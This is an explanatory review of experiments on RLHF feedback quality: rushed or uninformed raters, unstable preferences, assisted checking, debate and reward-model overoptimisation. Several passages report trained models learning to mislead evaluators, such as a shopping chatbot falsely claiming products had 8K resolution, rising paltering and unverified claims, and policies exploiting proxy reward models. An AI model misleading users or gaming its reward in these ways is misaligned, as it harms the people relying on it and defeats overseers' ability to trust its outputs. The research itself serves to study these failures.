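Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, which rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test. Raters judged these models on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, so the training method worked, and raters accepted wrong outputs far less often than after ordinary RLHF. Yet approval rose only slightly or fell, so a developer who went by approval alone would have preferred the ordinary RLHF model, whose correctness had not improved. On the reading task, the explanations were generally unconvincing because training had not rewarded convincing ones, and raters tended to choose "unsure".

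The time limit affects how far these results generalise. At 250 words a minute, a person could read about a fifth of a 5,000-token passage in three minutes, with no time left for the argument. Every answer was checkable, since the official labels came from people who had no time limit. The acceptance rates of 65% and 70% therefore measure what people miss in a hurry. Raters with more time would presumably do better, but the experiment didn't measure how much better.

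Still, raters are normally hurried in practice. Wen and colleagues point out that crowdsourced feedback often comes from anonymous users who spend about a minute on it. The time limit also can't be the whole cause, because the people whose judgements trained the first reward model for the reading task had no limit, and the policy still learned to mislead. Either those people made mistakes even without a time limit, or the reward model learned their judgements badly, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

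The study also asked raters only for a verdict of right or wrong, and it didn't compare raters of different ability. Both models had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than current models have. A stronger model would give fewer wrong answers, but I would not count on its arguments for them being any less persuasive.

### Features that only the chatbot can see

In the *RLHS* experiments, a chatbot advises a shopper who is choosing among three products and has no way to check what it says. The chatbot has a table of each product's features and the shopper doesn't, so the shopper has to ask to find out whether a television has 8K resolution. True utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid.

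A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper and supplied all the training feedback. In ordinary training, it compared two conversations as soon as they ended. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the purchase met the requirement. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. One chatbot trained with immediate feedback told a customer that two of the products had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight, both satisfaction and utility rose.

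The researchers then tested the chatbots on 200 people recruited through the research platform Prolific, using ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, half the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained with hindsight. They could ask about the required feature or the price before deciding whether to buy, and then rated the service from 1 to 5. After that, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

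| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants' first ratings were nearly the same for a chatbot that left people worse off than if they had bought nothing and for one that helped them. The first ratings of the harmful chatbot did not correlate significantly with true utility (p = 0.47). Trying harder would hardly have made participants' ratings more accurate unless they had disbelieved what the chatbot told them.

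Hindsight helps because immediate feedback depends on the shopper's belief about the product, which the chatbot's words can change. The simulated outcome comes from a model of the world that doesn't take those words as input, so exaggerating doesn't increase the reward. *RLHS* argues that this holds even if the simulator is inaccurate. That seems right about exaggeration, but a simulator that wrongly treated a court case as real would still reward a legal memo for citing it. The shopping experiment had a table of true product features to consult, but most long answers have no equivalent.

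The set-up is also artificial because the chatbot is fully informed and the user depends on it completely. The people in the study judged chatbots that had learned from a simulated person. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern using finer measures of chatbot behavior. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating. In a marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

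### Beliefs about what an AI can do

If raters use beliefs to fill gaps in what they see, changing a belief should change their choices even when what they see stays the same. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested this with videos of a simulated self-driving car.

Each pair of clips showed legal driving along the same path for the same length of time. In one clip the car drove cautiously, and in the other it drove faster, so a mistake then or soon afterwards could be dangerous. The faster clip is better if the car is skilful and worse if it isn't. Before judging 15 such pairs, one group of participants watched a video of the car obeying the traffic laws and overtaking safely. Another group watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither video.

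People who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious clips than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31, where 0 means the two groups overlap completely and 1 means they don't overlap at all. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. Of the 259 initial participants, 146 passed the checks on attention and data quality. The researchers analysed 46 per group, using only answers given with extreme confidence. The result is decent evidence that beliefs about an AI's ability can change preferences when those beliefs are pushed in opposite directions. It is weak evidence about how much preferences change, and weaker still for written answers.

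The nearest equivalent in text would be telling raters that a chatbot has a record of inventing citations, which would work like the news about lawyers in the earlier example.

Dandekar and colleagues also simulated what happens when the belief is false. An agent had to cross a grid with cliffs, and simulated raters compared its routes, assuming it would make random moves at a certain rate. When the agent never moved at random, raters who knew this produced an average return of 7.92, and raters who expected random moves half the time produced 3.47. When it did move at random half the time, raters with the accurate belief produced −7.36, and raters who assumed perfect control produced −8.45 because the agent learned to walk close to the cliffs. But when 10% of moves were random, raters who assumed perfect control produced a better return than raters with the accurate belief (3.11 against 1.47).

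They suggest showing raters representative samples of the current policy's behaviour during data collection. This would help raters update their beliefs as the policy changes. It would also let developers influence the ratings, since leaving failures out of the samples would make raters more trusting.

### Experts and search tools

One response to these results is to hire raters who know the subject. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) did this in *DeepFact* for deep research reports, which are long answers that AI systems write after searching the web. Each specialist had published a peer-reviewed paper in the area as first author. Each proposed six research questions, chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident checking, and judged about 40 claims from each report.

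The researchers hid some claims whose status they already knew among the others. They made most of these by introducing an error into a real sentence, such as misattributing a citation, reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. They classified 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

This accuracy is worse than it sounds because about four in five of the known claims were false. If each claim is simply supported or not, a person who rejected everything would have scored around 80%. The specialists must have accepted many of the planted errors. But planted errors aren't typical of what a report contains. Of the test claims without planted errors, 27% were unsupported, and the accuracy figure doesn't measure how well specialists judge those.

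They did much better as auditors. In three further rounds, an AI system gave its own verdict on a claim with evidence, and wherever it disagreed with the current label the specialist decided between them. Accuracy rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and then 90.9%, with a stronger system each time. The published breakdown of decisions matches the first of these rounds:

| Specialist's first verdict | AI's verdict | Specialist's final verdict | Share of known claims |
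|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

Specialists switched to the AI's verdict four times out of five when only the AI was right, and about one time in six when only they were right. Most of the remaining errors were on claims that both had got wrong, none of which the specialists corrected. Auditing relies on disagreement between the specialist and the AI, so it can't expose a mistake they share. The study also had no group that spent the extra hours rechecking without help, so some of the improvement may be due to a second look.

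Experts also disagree about which long answer is better overall. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), five annotators with advanced degrees, four of them specialists in computer science, read sets of three reports and ranked them by their own preference, with ties allowed. Agreement between annotators was 55.0%. One expert may want breadth and another precision, so they can disagree even if nobody misread a fact. Expertise alone therefore won't give a reward model a single ranking to learn.

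AI annotators with checking tools can outdo people on narrower questions, such as which of two long responses is more factual. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), they agreed with the ground truth more often than human annotators did. AI annotators' judgments also varied with the setup. Without the tools, changing the prompt and the way of reading off the answer moved GPT-4o's agreement from 63% to 78%.

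### Signs of accuracy

Raters may react to a citation without checking it. In *Search Arena* (2025), users compared answers from models that search the web and tended to favour answers with more citations. Irrelevant citations raised preference about as much as citations that supported the attached claim, with regression coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

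Newer evidence is more favourable to raters. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) examined human judgements of research answers and estimated how citations affected an answer's win rate. More citations in total lowered it by 6.5%, more diverse citations raised it by 11.7%, and mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list lowered it by 10.1%.

I think these findings are more consistent than they first appear. A rater can spot a citation that is missing from the reference list by looking at the page, but has to open a real source to find out that it has nothing to do with the claim. Raters seem to penalise the first fault and miss the second, although the two studies also used different people and different kinds of question. A policy trained on such judgements would learn to list every source it cites well before it learned to check that those sources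 are relevant to its claims.

### Helping raters check

Checking a long response is hard partly because it takes so much work, so researchers have tried giving some of that work to AI, with mixed early results. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT, a 2024 model that writes critiques of code, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than it did alone. The paper also mentions a trade-off between comprehensiveness and hallucination in CriticGPT's critiques, so a reviewer can end up investigating faults that don't exist.

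A Google DeepMind study tested human raters and an AI fact-checking assistant on 1,918 sentences from Gemini responses. The assistant splits each sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. Its confidence is the share of 50 repeated attempts that reached the same verdict. Raters recruited through Prolific, who worked alone but could search online, classified 75.1% of the sentences correctly. Their majority vote was correct for 80.6%, and the assistant was correct for 87.7%.

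However, the assistant's accuracy was only 60.5% on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, while the majority vote reached 71.3%. Sending just those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. To find out what to show people for these sentences, the researchers then tested nine versions of the assistant's output on separate groups.

Only one version significantly raised overall accuracy on the hard sentences, taking individual raters from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed them the search results and selected quotations, but not the assistant's reasoning or verdict. Where the hidden verdict was right, accuracy rose from 71.3% without help to 79.3%. Where it was wrong, the change from 61.5% to 64.0% was not significant.

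Also showing raters the assistant's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right, raising accuracy to 84–86%. But when the verdict was wrong, it made raters significantly less accurate than unaided ones, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Assistance adds errors when a person who would have judged the sentence correctly defers to a confident explanation. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people judging with AI help, likewise describes judges as difficult to help when they know that the AI is usually, but not always, right.

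Accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3% when evidence-assisted raters judged the hard sentences. The last two points of that gain are uncertain because the researchers compared these raters with unaided ones from an earlier wave, and many could have had practice in between. In a later wave, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%, and sending them the hard sentences brought accuracy on the whole set to 90.3%. Evidence no longer helped them significantly, and seeing the assistant's full reasoning with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate (p = 0.004).

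Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, but raters also slowed down, from about 25 sentences an hour in the first wave to about 13 across the four experiments of the last wave. They may have become more skilful or taken more care, and we can't tell which from the averages.

Debate is meant to counter deference by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. If one debater hides a fact, the other has a reason to bring it up. Jain and colleagues read the experiments from before 2025 as showing that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. In their own comparison, they tested a one-turn version with one argument for each verdict, and raters did about as well with it as without it. The arguments didn't mislead raters when the assistant was wrong, but they didn't help when the assistant was right, and raters may have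 ignored them.

Other recent studies are more encouraging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how accurately people with strong prior beliefs judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while advice from a single AI lowered it by 1.3%. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, and AI judges given human-like profiles reached 78.5%.

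*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded judges' beliefs before the debate, so as not to credit debate with answers they already knew. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but with a p-value of 1.0, that difference is not evidence that it did. After debate, judges were still wrong on more than four answers in ten, so their judgments would make poor training labels.

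### Hidden facts and limited effort

The shopping study shows most clearly that hidden facts alone can spoil feedback, because paying closer attention would not have helped its participants. After they learned the outcome, their ratings of the misleading chatbot fell by more than a point, although what they wanted from a television had not changed.

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, raters had everything they needed except time, and training still led the model toward errors they were likely to miss. This rules out laziness as the explanation for the rise in raters' mistakes, but not the time limit. None of these studies ran the comparison needed to separate the effects of time and information. That comparison would show the same responses to raters with more time, raters with more evidence, and raters with both, and count the wrong answers each group accepts.

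The fact-checking results give a hint of what such an experiment would find for short items. Practised raters who worked more slowly got no significant benefit from the assistant's evidence, which suggests that the evidence mostly saved beginners a search they could have done themselves. For single sentences, much of the problem may have been a lack of skill and effort.

Long reports are harder to check. Huang and colleagues needed over 400 hours to label 944 claims, or roughly 25 minutes a claim, and a report can contain hundreds. At that rate, an answer with thirty claims takes more than twelve hours to check. A developer who pays for ten minutes gets the rater's unchecked belief about nearly all of them, even though the rater could have looked up every one with enough time.

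## Experiments on whether raters' preferences stay the same

Raters with enough time to check every claim might still choose differently on another day, or if the question were worded differently. Using choices to measure utility assumes the person had a preference before anyone asked. Many psychologists think people often work out a preference on the spot, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. They call this a constructed preference.

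The classic evidence comes from gambling. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 261 male undergraduates pairs of bets, one with a better chance of winning and the other with a bigger prize. The participants chose a bet from each pair and later priced each bet separately. Those who had chosen the bet with the better chance of winning often put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize.

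Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of 10 dollars and another a 30% chance of 30 dollars, so both are worth 9 dollars on average. Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the amount to win and adjusting downwards. Someone who adjusts too little might price the first bet at 8 dollars and the second at 12, yet still choose the first. A choice between the bets has no natural starting point, so the size of the prize dominates prices but not choices. We can't reproduce both the prices and the choice by giving each bet a single number. Participants knew the odds and payoffs of each bet, so beliefs about missing facts can't explain the reversal. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

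Choices alone can also contradict each other. In 1969 Amos Tversky published an experiment with a series of gambles, each with a slightly better chance of winning and a slightly smaller prize than the one before. When choosing between adjacent gambles, some people ignored the small difference in probability and took the bigger prize. But when choosing between the first and the last, they took the one with the better chance of winning, so their preferences formed a cycle. Tversky had picked these participants because a first session suggested they were prone to this pattern, so the experiment doesn't measure how common it is. A rater could do the same with a series of answers, each slightly more accurate and slightly duller than the last.

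*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this literature to RLHF. It cites framing effects, such as people choosing differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate". It also cites Philip Converse's finding from the 1960s that people's answers to the same survey question at different times correlated only weakly on several political issues. Some respondents apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative.

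### Defending the rejected answer

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when someone switches their choice. The method comes from an experiment in which people picked one of two faces and then explained their choice while looking at the other face. They missed 87% of these switches, a failure psychologists call choice blindness.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific and gave each of them 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They saw both responses side by side and selected the one they thought was better. On half the trials, Wu showed them a single response on the next page, told them they had selected it, and asked why. On four of these ten trials, this was the response they had rejected.

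Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One participant chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page instead showed the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

| Participant's explanation | Share of swaps |
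|---|---|
| Objected that this was not the chosen response | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fit the original choice | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the rejected response on the page | 21.0% |
| Gave reasons too vague to fit either | 35.5% |

The 91% is weaker evidence against stable preferences than it appears. The original pair was no longer on the screen, so participants could notice a swap only if they remembered what they had just read. Some of the pairs may also have been very similar, because Wu only required the two texts to differ by slightly more than a tenth on a measure of edits. In over a third of the swaps, people defended their original choice without noticing that the page showed something else, so they seem to have kept their preference and paid little attention to the page.

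Some participants probably noticed the swaps and kept quiet, since nine who hadn't objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu considers this immaterial because annotation platforms collect only the label, and a silent objector would leave a corrupted label in place. But ordinary platforms record the label when the rater clicks and don't swap it, so the 91% doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong. To find out whether the swap changed anyone's preference, Wu would have had to show the pair again and ask for another choice. Earlier studies with faces and political attitudes did find such changes.

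Wu's tests on AI judges also suggest that memory matters. Wu told fifteen language models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. When the conversation included their reasoning, nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. When it included only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. However, six models detected nearly every false claim with or without their reasoning.

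The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on 56.1% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with their own annotators about 63% of the time. Both figures compare different people, so they don't measure whether any one person is consistent. Wu also asked participants for the better response, not the more helpful or more harmless one, which may have lowered agreement.

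### What flipped labels do to a reward model

To see how much unstable labels would matter, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 pairs after flipping a random share of the labels. Flipping 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses for a model with 86 million parameters. For a model with 2 billion parameters, halving the gap took 33%. Accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell much less. The table gives figures for the smaller model.

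| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy, percentage points | Test pairs ranked differently from the model with unflipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

Bradley–Terry predicts much of this. If a response wins a fraction $p$ of its comparisons and a share $s$ of the labels flips at random, it appears to win

$$p'=\tfrac12+(1-2s)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

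With $s=0.163$, a response that wins 88% of comparisons would appear to win 76%, and its score gap would fall from 2 to about 1.1. With unlimited data, random flips would shrink every gap but leave the ranking unchanged for any $s$ below one half. Smaller gaps are also appropriate when labels are less reliable.

With real, limited datasets, the ranking does change. When 30% of labels were flipped, accuracy fell by only 4.5 points, although a fifth of the test pairs changed order. Both figures would result if about 12% of pairs went from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect bad labels, as Wu argues. However, some pairs that the model scores almost equally may have changed order because of ordinary variation between training runs.

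The damage depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu flipped the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the order of 40% of test pairs changed, compared with 23% for the pairs with the largest gaps. Wu argues that unstable labels are concentrated among close pairs, so random flipping understates the problem. But Wu reversed every label in the group, whereas a rater with no preference who guesses would reverse only about half, so the 40% is closer to a worst case.

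Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt. The model trained with half the labels flipped did no better than random picking, as measured by the scores of the model trained on unflipped labels. This is unsurprising, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. The scores it gave its own picks rose with the number of candidates, which is also unsurprising, because the highest of 64 scores tends to exceed the highest of two whatever the scores measure. More surprisingly, its scores still tended to rise with response length (a rank correlation of 0.39), so reward models may favor longer responses by default when the labels are uninformative.

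### Asking the same person again

The direct test is to show someone the same pair of answers twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, and only one answer used stored personal information. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. The last column below shows how consistently a rater would have to lean toward one answer to produce the same agreement by chance alone.

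| First judgement | Preferred the same answer again | Rate | Equivalent steady leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 71–29 |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 85–15 |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 80–20 |

The calculation ignores ties and assumes that a person picks answer A independently each time with the same probability $p$. The chance of picking the same answer twice is then $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is 68% when $p$ is 0.8.

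Raters repeated strong preferences more often, but with so few comparisons the 15-point difference could easily be chance. The scale also included "about the same", so some of the 24 changes may have been to a tie. The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on the "much better" pairs, even though a quarter of those judgements had also changed.

A rater who changes their answer may still have a preference. Someone who picks A 75% of the time leans towards A, yet will contradict themselves in 37.5% of repeats. Bradley–Terry can represent this leaning as a score gap of about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such a split can be a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. Training becomes a problem when the answers vary with something the model should not learn, such as the wording or order of the options. A repeat test that keeps everything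 on the screen the same can't detect this.

People can be more consistent when describing responses than when choosing between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. No rating moved by more than one point. On a five-point preference scale, a one-point change could turn a slight preference into a tie but could not reverse it.

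Pooled preferences can be very stable too. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected comparisons of different ways to place advertisements in chatbot answers, and repeatedly split the data into random halves. The preferences estimated from the two halves matched closely, with a reliability of 0.975 for labeled advertisements and 0.966 for unlabeled ones. This shows that individual variation largely averages out. Comparing the halves would not reveal a bias caused by the interface, because both halves used the same one.

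Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses. They found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same person had scored, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the two exchanges were identical. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, meaning that the content gave the rater nothing to have a preference about. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received scores of 87 and 54, and a rater could see that answer as balanced or as evasive. These counts cover only cases that had already failed the consistency test, so they don't show what share of all ratings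 are non-attitudes.

### Ratings against rankings

Scoring a single response resembles pricing a bet, and picking one of two resembles choosing between bets. If raters behave like Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers, their scores and choices should sometimes disagree. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people score single responses from 1 to 7 and separately compare pairs, with "equal" as an option. Rankings derived from the scores disagreed with the direct comparisons in 58% of 500 cases.

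Some of these reversals seem to happen because annotators, like the gamblers, change which qualities they emphasize. They gave the denser response a higher score when rating the responses separately, but preferred the more accurate one when they saw the two together.

However, the 58% includes ties as well as reversals. Bansal and colleagues count a disagreement if a rater scores two responses 7 and 7 and then prefers one of them, although a seven-point scale may be too coarse to show a small preference. Equal scores were probably common, because about 80% of responses scored above 4 and people gave many of them the top score. The responses in inconsistent pairs were also closer in perceived quality than those in consistent pairs. Some of the disagreement may also be between people, since four annotators supplied the labels.

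Counting ties separately can greatly change how consistent preferences appear. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked two researchers to rank AI-written research proposals and compared the preferences implied by their rankings. The two agreed exactly in only 44% of cases. In another 46%, one saw a tie and the other had a preference, and in the remaining 10% they preferred opposite proposals. The study compares two people, but one person's judgements on different days could show the same pattern. If a platform doesn't allow ties, a rater who is consistently indifferent has to guess, and will seem to change their mind about half the time.

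The choice of method can still affect a developer's conclusions. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on rankings, both from an AI annotator, and used each to select the best of several responses. When people judged the results by ranking, selection with the ranking-trained model beat the unaided language model by 11.2 percentage points, and selection with the score-trained model beat it by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the leads were 4 points for the ranking-trained model and 5 for the score-trained model, a difference too small to mean much.

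### Teaching raters how to choose

Two people can value the same things and still choose differently because they answer different questions. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two driving clips. In one, a car speeds towards a wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, a car scrapes a wall and escapes. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but the second shows better driving. A clip's regret is how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones, and in a simple grid game it fitted people's choices better than total reward did.

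In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) then tried to push participants towards one rule or the other. All participants first learned how many points each event in a delivery game was worth, so the groups worked from the same values. The table shows whether their choices moved towards the intended rule.

| Intervention | People per group | Towards total reward | Towards decision quality |
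|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each path's total or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then judging a different game | 10 | Yes | No clear change |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significant |

The rewording replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?". In a version of the game with random teleportation, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where each path would leave them, but it significantly moved their choices towards the decision-quality rule.

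Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as a way to improve RLHF, because an algorithm learns better from people who choose the way it assumes they do. Their results mostly support this, but when people were trained to go by total reward, the reward learned from their choices performed poorly even though the choices fitted the rule. The results also make a good fit harder to interpret, because if raters follow a rule that a developer taught them, the fit is little evidence of what they would have preferred without the training.

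These experiments used games and small groups. The difference between the two rules largely disappears for a single written response, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out, so the results apply more directly to AI agents that take many steps. PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, provides some evidence about wording in text. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the same person's ratings of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. The ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%.

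In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to one request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a constructed preference that depended on surface wording. But both requests used technical language, and a rater who knew little about reactors might not have realised that the second was dangerous. Such a rater would have lacked a fact but might still have had a stable view of sabotage.

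### Whether the labels are preferences at all

Ghafouri and colleagues use this evidence to argue more broadly that researchers have put great effort into combining different raters' preferences without first asking whether the labels are preferences. They place labels on a spectrum from non-attitudes, which contain no information about values, to genuine preferences. A genuine preference should be stable over time and across equivalent wordings, predict what the person does, and fit with their related attitudes. They grant that many RLHF labels probably qualify, particularly when one response is clearly better.

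They also consider the reply that a richer statistical model could absorb the inconsistency, for instance by giving each rater a separate noise level. They answer that the errors are not symmetric. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may partly explain this, though. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so consistent raters could have higher averages for that reason alone.

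Ghafouri and colleagues also respond to the objection that the inconsistencies come from inattention and that better screening would fix them. They report that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that raters' demographic and psychological traits predict almost none of the inconsistency. They answer the objection that repeated measurements cost too much by arguing that repeating a small subset of items would be informative. This seems right, and a developer could do it without accepting the rest of their argument.

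They have a weaker answer to the objection that RLHF works well enough in practice. They acknowledge that nobody knows how common these problems are across RLHF data, or whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce better reward models. Their evidence supports checking labels for stability, but doesn't show that most labels would fail.

Raters whose preferences stay the same can still give incorrect labels. Ghafouri and colleagues note that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look reliable even if the developer meant something else.

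### Length and difficulty of checking

None of these experiments tested whether preferences become less stable as responses get longer. Wu's responses had at most 500 characters, and Bansal and colleagues capped theirs at a length of 128, presumably counted in tokens. A greeting produced the widest swing in PRISM. The three-day repeat study used full answers from current chatbots but broke down its results by strength of preference, not length.

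Raters' preferences could plausibly be less stable for long responses, because a rater may skim different passages on different days and has more qualities to weigh against each other. But two long responses can also differ more obviously than two short ones, which would make the choice easier to repeat. The evidence so far links instability more to how close the responses are in quality than to length, and responses of any length can be close in quality.

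There is just as little evidence on whether difficulty of checking makes preferences change. Nothing in the "Hello" exchange needed checking, so hidden facts can't explain those three scores. Conversely, a rater who can't check a claim may believe it for months and keep making the same choice. Dandekar and colleagues' experiment with driving videos suggests that choices shift when beliefs do, but it compared different groups and didn't ask anyone to judge the same pair twice. A direct test would have the same people judge the same long and short answers twice, and give some of those people the missing evidence in between. The people who received no evidence would show how much choices drift by themselves, and any further change in the others would be due to what they had learned.

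## Experiments on reward models under optimisation

Even if raters never contradicted themselves and always judged a text by the same rule, training could still go wrong, because it pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. To measure the effect of these mistakes, researchers need the true value of responses at every stage of optimisation, and human judgements on that scale are very expensive.

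In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT work and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one this "gold" model scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on up to 90,000 of these labels, then optimised against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

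The proxy score kept rising as optimisation went on, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. These scores are averages, and the results for single questions are less regular. The table shows which answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest as the number of candidates increased.

| Candidates | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
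|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

### How far best-of-n selection moves a policy

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n selection, in which the policy generates $n$ responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The procedure involves no retraining, but it acts like a new policy whose KL divergence from the original has an exact formula.

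To derive it, let $u$ be the share of the original policy's responses that score below a given response. For that response to win, the other $n-1$ candidates must all score lower, which has probability $u^{n-1}$, and any of the $n$ candidates could be the winner. Selection therefore multiplies the response's probability by $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor among the winners. Since the average of $\ln u$ among winners is $-1/n$,

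$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n+(n-1)\left(-\frac1n\right)=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n=64$ this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2. The formula assumes that no two responses tie, and it depends only on $n$. Picking the best of 64 responses therefore moves the policy equally far whether the reward model is perfect or useless, so the distance measures the amount of search rather than the quality of the chosen response.

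### The curves

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows simple curves when plotted against $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. If the starting policy scores zero, the curves for best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning are

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ governs the initial rise and $\beta$ governs how strongly the curve bends down. (Each method has its own coefficients, and this $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty.) The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back at zero at twice that distance. The next table uses $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, which are made-up values for illustration.

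| Candidates, n | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these coefficients, a developer using best-of-n selection would have to sample about 24 million candidates per prompt to lose the whole gain, which would take too much compute to be practical. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, because each training step starts from the policy that the last step produced. In the experiments without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

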